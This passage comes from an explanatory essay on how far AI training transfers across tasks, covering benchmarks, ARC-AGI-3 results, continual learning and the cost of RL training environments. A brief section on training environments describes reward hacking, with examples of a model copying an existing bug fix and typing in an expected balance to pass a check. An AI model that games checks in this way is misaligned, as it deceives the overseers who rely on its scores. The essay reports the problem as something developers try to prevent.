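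The starting score can also vary a lot between experiments. In their training logs, the untrained model got about 40 percent on MATH500. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured 71.6 percent for the same model on the same questions. From there, training on mathematics added only 8 points. Most of this gain does seem to come from better reasoning, because the share of questions with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 19.6 percent.

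Training on ordinary chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 5,000 chat requests, scoring its answers with a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. This copy reached 79.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 79.8 for the copy trained on mathematics, and the two were about equal on a basic programming test. The gain in mathematics therefore probably comes mostly from making better use of what the model already knew. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On a test of open-ended conversation, the model's win rate rose from 4 percent to 30 after mathematics training and to 61 after chat training.

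Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write out its reasoning, which left less for further training to bring out. They trained copies of it on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in programming, or in subjects that depend on background knowledge. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average elsewhere by 1.8. It helped somewhat with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with medicine, law or finance. Even the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy tests. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that such subjects lack a common method of reasoning. Their models were mostly small, so the result may not hold for current ones.

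For the cost formula, it matters more whether training in one domain makes later training in another more productive. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a model in two domains, one after the other. Across the twelve ordered pairs, training in the first domain raised the final score in the second five times, by at most 2.5 points, and lowered it seven times, by as much as 7.6. Later training could also undo earlier gains. A model trained on science and then mathematics fell from 38 to 25 percent in science, whereas one trained in the opposite order reached 41 percent.

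That is weak evidence that training in one domain reduces the number of problems needed in another. However, the model always received all 5,000 problems in the second domain, and earlier training might help more when only a few dozen problems are available. Interference is also partly avoidable. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on a mix of logic, mathematics and science problems, it scored 95 percent on logic, compared with 88 percent after training on logic alone.

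### Habits that carry over

Experiments with larger models and longer tasks are more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and websites. Although none of these was a software-engineering task, the model's success rate at fixing problems in real software projects rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. Its success rate on a test of command-line work rose from 44.9 to 47.7 percent.

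After training on office work, the model ran a formal test in 73 percent of its attempts at the software problems, up from 38 percent, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Checking one's work and changing no more than necessary are useful in almost any job, which could explain why the office training helped with software.

Mehta and colleagues' results warrant caution because they come from one training run, and some of the office tasks used a command line. Before reinforcement learning, the model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so it may have copied good habits instead of discovering them through practice. The researchers work for Surge AI, which makes training tasks of this kind.

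In October, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, skipped the imitation stage and trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks, with about eight attempts at each. The model improved on all six programming tests they tried. One test requires building complete systems, which can take an AI up to ten hours, far longer than anything in the training. The model completed one of the 20 systems before training and five after. On another test, half of the model's failed attempts before this training passed at least 86 percent of the checks for the new feature. Training mostly taught it to finish the work, for example by meeting every requirement and not breaking features that already worked.

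This is transfer within programming, so it cannot show that the same habits would help in law. Similarly, in *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 2,000 tasks in simulated environments raised scores on two outside tests of software tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. This is a small version of what Barnett and colleagues predicted for training across thousands of environments.

A model with these habits would be better at paying an office's suppliers, because it would check the totals and reread the rules before sending money. But someone would still need to tell it about the landlord's exception.

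### The common factor in benchmark scores

Comparisons between models seem to suggest much broader transfer. The research group Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Its capabilities index puts every model on one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together.

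But correlation across models does not show that training one model in mathematics would improve its coding. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also correlate, because both increase with age. A model from 2026 was trained with more computation and more data in nearly every subject than a model from 2023, so it would do better in nearly every subject even if training in one did not help with the others. Epoch AI notes that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations for this reason.

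AI models may improve at many tasks together for either of two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the contingent explanation, developers improve each ability separately, but improve many at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

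A second, much weaker factor slightly favours the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at using computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the first extreme were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and that work evidently did not make those models exceptional at mathematics. Newer Claude models are far better at mathematics, but outsiders don't know enough about the training data to tell whether the improvement came from transfer or from training in mathematics.

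### Uneven performance

AI models are much further along in some kinds of work than in others, which would be surprising if one ability determined performance in all of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the time a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure beyond software. In mid-2025, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter than the horizons for software, science questions and contest mathematics.

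AI systems have since become much better at using computers. Epoch AI earlier reported that the best systems completed a little over 40 percent of tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, while people completed about 73 percent and typically needed less than two minutes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6 percent of tasks in a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes each. But performance is still uneven across tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

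AI's abilities also vary widely within mathematics. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, recalled that in 2024 AI could solve olympiad geometry problems in seconds but struggled with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. It missed a gold medal that year because the contest happened to have two combinatorics problems. Patel had once asked Sanderson whether a system that could win gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson correctly predicted that winning gold would be one more benchmark.

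Success on very hard problems doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary jobs, and a single number for general ability could hide the gap. In November 2026, Patel observed that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". Patel therefore calls it a narrow intelligence, but acknowledges that it does practically everything better than GPT-3 did.

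General models now do work that specialised systems used to do. Epoch AI contrasts AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, with language models, which were trained to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised models on many language-processing tasks.

The success of language models is evidence against the idea that each kind of task needs its own kind of system. It is weaker evidence of how many examples the models needed, because the web text they were trained on may already have contained many examples of those tasks.

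### Amodei and Sutskever

Dario Amodei expects training on many tasks to generalise widely. In the 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel argued that if models need tasks with checkable answers, they are not really general. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that models already generalise a lot beyond such tasks, and that even if they didn't, AI could still do all the checkable work, including software engineering.

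Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He said a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, would probably have the better career. He also suggested that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make models look more capable than they are in practice.

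Of these experiments, the office-work one best supports Amodei's claim, because the model improved at a kind of work it had not practised. The results for logic puzzles, law and medicine count against a strong version of the claim. But Amodei's plan involves far more varied training than any of these experiments used, so failure to transfer from mathematics alone does not refute the claim.

Patel's example of GPT-6 fits Sutskever's account, since the model can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but still cannot do an ordinary job. But Sutskever was comparing models with people, and none of the transfer experiments tested people. A person who practised 363 office tasks might not get noticeably better at fixing software either. To test his claim, researchers would have to give people and models the same practice and then the same unfamiliar work.

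In the interview with Amodei, Patel said that a human video editor needs about six months to learn an employer's preferences and tastes. A model without that experience could fail at the job even if its general skills transfer perfectly well, so its failure would not be clear evidence of poor transfer. Mowshowitz bets that an early 2026 model could have learned most of the job if someone had given it the same six months of attention and it had kept detailed notes.

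## Learning a new task from a few examples during use

The transfer experiments measured how much training in one kind of work improves a model at others. Broad training might also help a model learn new tasks faster during use. The model could then learn to pay an office's suppliers from an explanation and a few invoices, with no training on that office's rules, which would make the long tail much easier to cover.

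### How a model learns to learn

A page of text often contains a small task. If ten lines each pair an English word with its Finnish translation, a model can better predict the eleventh by working out what the lines have in common. It could also do this by memorising the list, but a network can store only a limited number of lists. As the number of tasks grows, learning one procedure for working out the task from the input takes less capacity than memorising each list.

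With only a few training tasks, though, memorising works better. Suppose each task is to multiply a number by a hidden factor $w$, and the answers contain some random noise. In training, the model met only two factors, −1 and 1. A memoriser uses the examples in its input just to decide which of the two applies, while a general learner estimates the factor from scratch. Assume that factors in general follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, that the noise has variance 0.25, and that every example has an input of 1. After $n$ examples with an average answer of $\bar{y}$, the general learner's best estimate is

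$$\hat{w} = \frac{n}{n + 0.25}\,\bar{y}$$

The table assumes that the average answer happens to equal the true factor:

| True factor | Examples | Memoriser's estimate | General learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The memoriser needs only one example to get a known task right, but on a new task, further examples move its answer away from the correct one. If training had included thousands of factors, one of them would nearly always be close to the new factor, so the two strategies would give almost the same answers and memorising would have little advantage left.

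In 2022, Louis Kirsch and colleagues looked for this switch in networks that classified handwritten digits. They made each task by randomly scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels. The network read a series of labelled images and had to label the next one. It memorised the tasks when it was trained on only a few. Somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands of tasks, it began to learn from the examples instead, and could then handle new scramblings and pictures of clothing. Near that threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights could end up either memorising the tasks or learning from the examples.

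Allan Raventós and colleagues measured the threshold more exactly in 2023. In their tasks, the answer was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise, and the network had to infer the weights from up to 16 examples. They compared the network with two formulas, one optimal for the list of training tasks and one optimal for all possible tasks of this kind. Longer training brought the network closer to the first formula when there were about 16,000 training tasks or fewer, and closer to the second when there were about 33,000 or more. The second result is surprising because the network never trained on a task outside the list, and the first formula would still have given it a slightly lower training loss.

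Aaditya Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that a network's ability to learn from examples can appear and then fade if training continues, as the network slowly memorises its training data. Stronger weight decay helped to preserve the ability. Yue Lu and colleagues analysed a simplified network in 2024 and found that the number of training tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, although the space of possible tasks grows far faster.

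All of these tasks come from one narrow family, and training a network to learn any weighted sum from 16 examples does not teach it how to learn bookkeeping. The experiments show that a learner can generalise to an entire family after training on a small part of it, and Amodei's plan depends on this kind of generalisation. But nobody knows how many families of work there are, or how many tasks from each a model would have to train on to generalise to the rest.

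### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether leading models can learn unfamiliar tasks. It is the third in a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and it follows his view that intelligence is how efficiently one learns new skills. In the first two versions, the player saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid into the other. In the third, the player has to learn a game.

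In the games that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are for official scoring and 55 are for a competition.

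The score compares the player's actions with a human baseline. If the baseline on a level is $h$ actions and the player takes $a$, the player earns

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25 percent of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) says that thinking between actions does not lower the score. Later levels count for more. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says it is the median of players who finished the level, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable.

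A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 requires better play than a typical human's. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent. Someone who finished every level with about 44 percent more actions than the baseline would get the same score.

Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months:

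| Model | Month (2026) | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The models in the spring repeatedly misidentified new games as Tetris, Pong or other classics, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout and looked for a paddle and a ball. Similarly, the memoriser in the arithmetic example picks the closest task it has memorised. The models also identified separate facts without connecting them. Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key turned a bucket and another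 poured paint, but not that it had to aim the bucket before pouring.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was learning the games from less experience than people needed. On the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing less experience than AI systems, even after the systems could finish the games. But the model used a great deal of computation and cost far more than human testers did. One full run cost about 17,000 dollars, or about 315 dollars a game if it covered the 55 scoring games once, while the testers earned about 13 dollars for each game they tried.

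### What the two set-ups show

Both set-ups run the same model on the same games without game-specific hints, but they differ in what the model can remember. In July, Bigio and Sanders found that the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

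GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect even more clearly. On the adapted set-up, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level of reasoning effort, including none. On the standard set-up, where it had to choose what to write down for later, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent. It could evidently learn the games but often failed to record what it had learned in a form it could use.

ARC Prize prefers to compare models in the standard set-up and argues that a truly general system should succeed in it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it defended a common interface as the fairest test of the model alone. That is reasonable, but an employer can use whichever settings work best, so the adapted score is the better guide to how well a model can learn within one session, while the standard score better indicates how well it would resume the work after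 a break with only its notes.

Researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set-up designed by hand for a known game. The model scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The people who designed the set-up had done much of the learning. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition did not have this advantage, because the competition's games were private. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that runs offline. Tufa Labs' prize-winning entry in June had used a small open model that wrote and ran Python code to work out each game.

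### Whether practice explains the rise

Developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of its test, by accident or on purpose. A model can generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, until the training puzzles cover the possible puzzles so densely that a new one leaves little to work out. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering.

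There is some evidence of the same thing with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of that type but cannot tell what data Anthropic used.

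Practice cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled with no change to its weights, and the official games are private and deliberately unlike one another. Even if developers trained on thousands of similar games, a model that then learns a new one in fewer moves than a person has acquired a real ability to learn games in that family. The Witness results suggest that the family may be narrower than one would expect from the scores. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score on its own test as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most work has neither.

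### Learning from written instructions

At work, someone usually explains the rules or hands over a manual, so people rarely have to discover them by pressing keys. The equivalent for an AI agent is a skill document, a folder of written instructions that may also contain scripts and reference material. The agent first sees only the title and a short description, and opens the rest if it seems relevant.

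Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested how much these documents help on 87 tasks from eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. The documents had to explain how to do a type of task without revealing the answer to the test task. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 percent without the documents to 50.5 percent with them. On tasks with exactly one document, it rose from 32.2 to 50.2 percent.

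The gains were largest in natural science, at 29 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 10. Li and colleagues suggest that documents help most with specialised procedures that are scarce in pretraining text. Short, focused documents worked much better than exhaustive ones, which added less than a point. But even with expert instructions, the models failed about half the time, so some of these tasks must need more than an explanation, at least for models of that generation.

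Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found three flawed tasks, in which the document contained a requirement for passing that was missing from the task itself. In one, the model had to calculate a distance to within ten metres, which was possible only with a particular map projection that was not specified in the task. Without these three tasks, the average gain in their data falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points. They found no task on which the documents did statistically significant harm, although with at most three attempts per condition they could easily have missed some.

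The map projection is a flaw in a test of learning, but it is quite realistic as a model of office life, where a newcomer also has to be told about rules such as the landlord's exception.

Models were much worse at writing such documents for themselves. Three of the strongest combinations that Li and colleagues tested scored 8 to 12 points lower when they wrote their own documents before starting than when they had none. Sometimes the model never found what it had written. In other cases, writing the documents took effort away from the task, or the instructions were stated confidently but wrong.

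Checking attempts before compiling documents from them seems to make a large difference. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a service sold by the authors' company, Zep AI, that uses only attempts with verified outcomes. Documents based on a strong model's attempts raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points on the same tasks. Most of the gain came on tasks the strong model had already solved, and the main tests did not include new tasks. An office could therefore pay an expensive model to work out its supplier payments once and have a cheaper one repeat them, but the results are weaker evidence that such documents help with new problems.

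### When the session ends

What a model learns in a session is lost when the session ends unless it is saved in notes. In a widely read essay from June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave this as his main reason for doubting that AGI was close. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes the essay at length. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, the model's first four or so paragraphs were bad. Its suggestions became useful after he rewrote those paragraphs, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next session.

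Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each leave at their first mistake. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play Charlie Parker from the instructions. No student will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become, because playing depends on adjustments that nobody can put into words.

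Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that this does not matter for the direction AI is taking. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes his view that larger systems will soon produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. Mowshowitz argues similarly that Patel could have given the model a set of edited paragraphs at the start of every session. A programmer whose model keeps undoing an important change can leave a comment in the code explaining the reason for the change.

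Much of what a worker hears and reads on the job could fit into a model's input. At 2,000 words an hour, the rate in Patel's estimate for childhood, six months of full-time work would involve about 2 million words, or roughly 2.8 million tokens. By early 2026, several models could accept 1 to 2 million tokens. A video editor's conversations with an employer would nearly fit in full, and good notes on them would fit easily. The footage would not fit, and models often make poor use of very long inputs.

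The ARC-AGI-3 results support Lambert's view for anything a model can learn in one sitting. They also support part of Patel's case, because GPT-6 Astra lost 36 points when it had to depend on notes it chose to keep, and GPT-6.2 Astra still lost 30. Claude Fable 5.2's 79 percent suggests that models are getting better at working from such notes. But a person can finish one of these games in about 20 minutes, and keeping track of a job for months is a much harder test of memory.

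Some skills may be impossible to convey in notes. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three examples of an operation on binary digits. For XOR, which gives 1 when two digits differ, adding the operation's name improved accuracy more than adding a full description. Neither helped with the opposite operation, XNOR. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in print as "XNOR", so the models had presumably learned to apply it in pretraining. A description of XNOR did not replace that training. Larger models would surely manage XNOR, but they may have the same difficulty with procedures that are as unfamiliar to them as XNOR was to these models.

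An author reply in the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives the general version of this objection. Learning from the input can only select among possibilities the model can already represent, so a longer input will not help if the right idea is not among them.

### Changing the weights during use

The alternative is to let the weights change while the model is in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned earlier. Mixing old data with the new reduces forgetting. So does LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, but LoRA works better for small adjustments than for large new skills.

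In the essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave the same odds for the end of 2028, largely because he expected automated AI research to speed up progress. In that scenario, developers retrain a model on its recent work every week, and later every day. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people also learn on the job by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. In his view, models are worse at this because they learn less from each attempt and judge their own success less reliably. The failure of the self-written documents in *SkillsBench* fits the second explanation.

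Berthon and colleagues propose a compromise between notes and retraining. They keep the model frozen and train a few new "words" for its vocabulary, each a set of numbers that stands for one skill. In tests on sequences of digits, the model could combine a new word with skills that weren't used to train that word, and could use two separately trained words together. The method also worked on *Skill-Mix*, a writing test that requires several language skills at once. But each word needs its own training set, and methods of this kind work only if the new skill is not too different from what the model can already do.

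Google's researchers have instead changed the network's design. Their Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds, so that the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve the old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several tests. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes such research as a sign that learning through the weights may be closer than most people assume.

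Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. HOPE has at most 1.3 billion parameters, and people still have to prepare its training data. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own data from its experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Google tested how well HOPE remembered, but not whether it could learn a new skill in a real job.

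## Training task by task: what it costs and where it stops paying

Developers can train a model on a task instead of leaving each copy to learn it during use. Premise 5 of the long-tail argument is that developers cannot get the examples for rare tasks at an acceptable cost. The acceptable cost depends on how much the ability will earn, so testing the premise requires figures for both the examples' cost and the expected earnings.

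### How a task gets into training

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers in early 2026 for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Engineers first build a training environment, perhaps a working copy of a spreadsheet program or of Airbnb's website. Other people then write practice tasks for it, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. One copied application may have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

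Specialists write many of these tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, doctors help write medical tasks and lawyers legal ones, usually on contracts of at least three months. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

Practice tasks must also be the right difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of its first attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If the model never succeeds, another specialist may have to show that the task is possible by solving it without seeing the answer. Once the model passes about 70 percent of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

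The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. A model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. In the bookkeeping case, a scoring program that checked only the final balance could reward a model for typing in the expected number. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing, and the founder of one supplier considers quality control harder than finding experts.

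### What developers pay

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One practice task | 200 to 2,000 dollars, rarely 20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About 20,000 dollars |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About 300,000 dollars |
| Supplier's contract with a developer | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February reinforcement learning made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, an older data supplier, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

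Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material, had revenue of 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from AI developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the specialists. The Information found these figures in a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) summarised its report in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In November, Mercor raised 750 million dollars at a valuation of 20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve.

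Foody has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but critics of current AI draw a related one. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compares the industry to the expert systems era, when companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into code. Millidge takes the need for so much expert material as a sign that models lack the core of learning. The spending is good evidence that models still benefit from task-specific training, but not that they couldn't learn the same tasks another way, since a developer would pay for this training whenever it was cheaper or more reliable than the alternatives.

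Computation still costs much more than data. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

### The cost of the attempts

Writing a practice task may cost less than letting a model attempt it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. They price the tokens at 15 dollars per million, which xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model:

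$$64 \times 0.5 \text{ million tokens} \times 15 \text{ dollars per million} = 480 \text{ dollars}$$

If a developer uses the practice task in five training runs, the attempts cost 2,400 dollars. They concluded that saving a few hundred dollars on a poorly made task is a false economy, and predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Some months later, Barber and Denain found mostly lower prices.

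A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per attempt. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining. During most of pretraining, a model can gain about 3 bits from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may have to write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, to gain one bit. Ord estimates that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

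These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that knowing whether an attempt succeeded may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects that the shortage of information limits breadth more than depth, so models would become very good at the tasks developers choose, with fewer unplanned gains on other tasks.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining could never do. Its explanation is that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern incidental details of the text. As evidence, it notes that a model trained to imitate its own successful attempts gets feedback on every token but improves less. Patel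 had made a similar concession in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast.

This reply explains success on the chosen task, but it supports Ord's point about breadth. It describes reinforcement learning as sharply improving one kind of task while having little effect on others, or slightly harming them. When a model hardly ever succeeds at a task, developers first need "mid-training", which resembles pretraining but uses material similar to the target task. A rare task may therefore need its own demonstrations before reinforcement learning can begin.

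In a second essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord compares more training with more thinking time. On an OpenAI chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised a mathematics score from about 33 to 66 percent, while 100 times as much thinking time raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Since training gave about half the improvement, matching the gain from thinking time would take $100^2$, or 10,000, times as much training. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate rests on a few points from a chart with no numbers on one axis. In another study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with a better training method than with GRPO.

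Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, attempts that cost $2,400 now would cost $240 to $480 a year later. But developers tend to move on to longer tasks. Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to become five times as long each year, which would use up most or all of the saving.

### The break-even point

These prices give a rough idea of what it costs to add one task, meaning a whole kind of work. Suppose it takes a 300,000-dollar environment and 200 practice tasks, each costing 1,000 dollars plus 2,400 dollars in attempts. The total cost, $F$, is 980,000 dollars, or about 1 million.

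Now suppose that the most valuable task is worth $V$ to the developer and that the task at rank $r$ is worth $V/r$. Training pays as long as

$$\frac{V}{r} > F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{V}{F}$$

If $V$ is 1 billion dollars, the developer should stop after 1,000 tasks. If there are a million tasks in all, those 1,000 cover 52 percent of the total value, by the same calculation as for coverage by frequency. Cutting $F$ to 100,000 dollars moves the limit to 10,000 tasks but raises coverage only to 68 percent. The developer still spends the same total, because it trains on ten times as many tasks at a tenth of the cost each.

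The shape of the tail matters too:

| Value of the task at rank $r$ | $F$ = 1 million dollars | $F$ = 100,000 | $F$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V/r^{0.9}$ (fatter tail) | 40% | 61% | 87% |
| $V/r$ | 52% | 68% | 84% |
| $V/r^{1.2}$ (thinner tail) | 76% | 86% | 92% |

A fatter tail leaves more of the work uncovered at today's prices, but it also makes each cut in cost more worthwhile.

Shared skills could reduce $F$ the most. If they cut the cost of each task by 99 percent, the limit in the middle row would move from 1,000 tasks to 100,000. The developer's profit, before paying to teach those skills, would rise by about 4.6 billion dollars, so the developer could spend up to that much on broad training that no single task would justify.

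**Environments written by AI** already exist for programming. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software. It kept a change only if the change made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing else. This and other filters left 21,336 practice tasks. Another method has a model insert bugs into working code, which greatly increases the supply of tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

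Even if AI made every environment and practice task for free, the attempts in this example would still cost 480,000 dollars. The savings would roughly halve $F$ but add only about 5 points of coverage. Quality may also suffer, since a researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. An automated pipeline also needs raw material, and few offices publish their accounts with tests for checking them.

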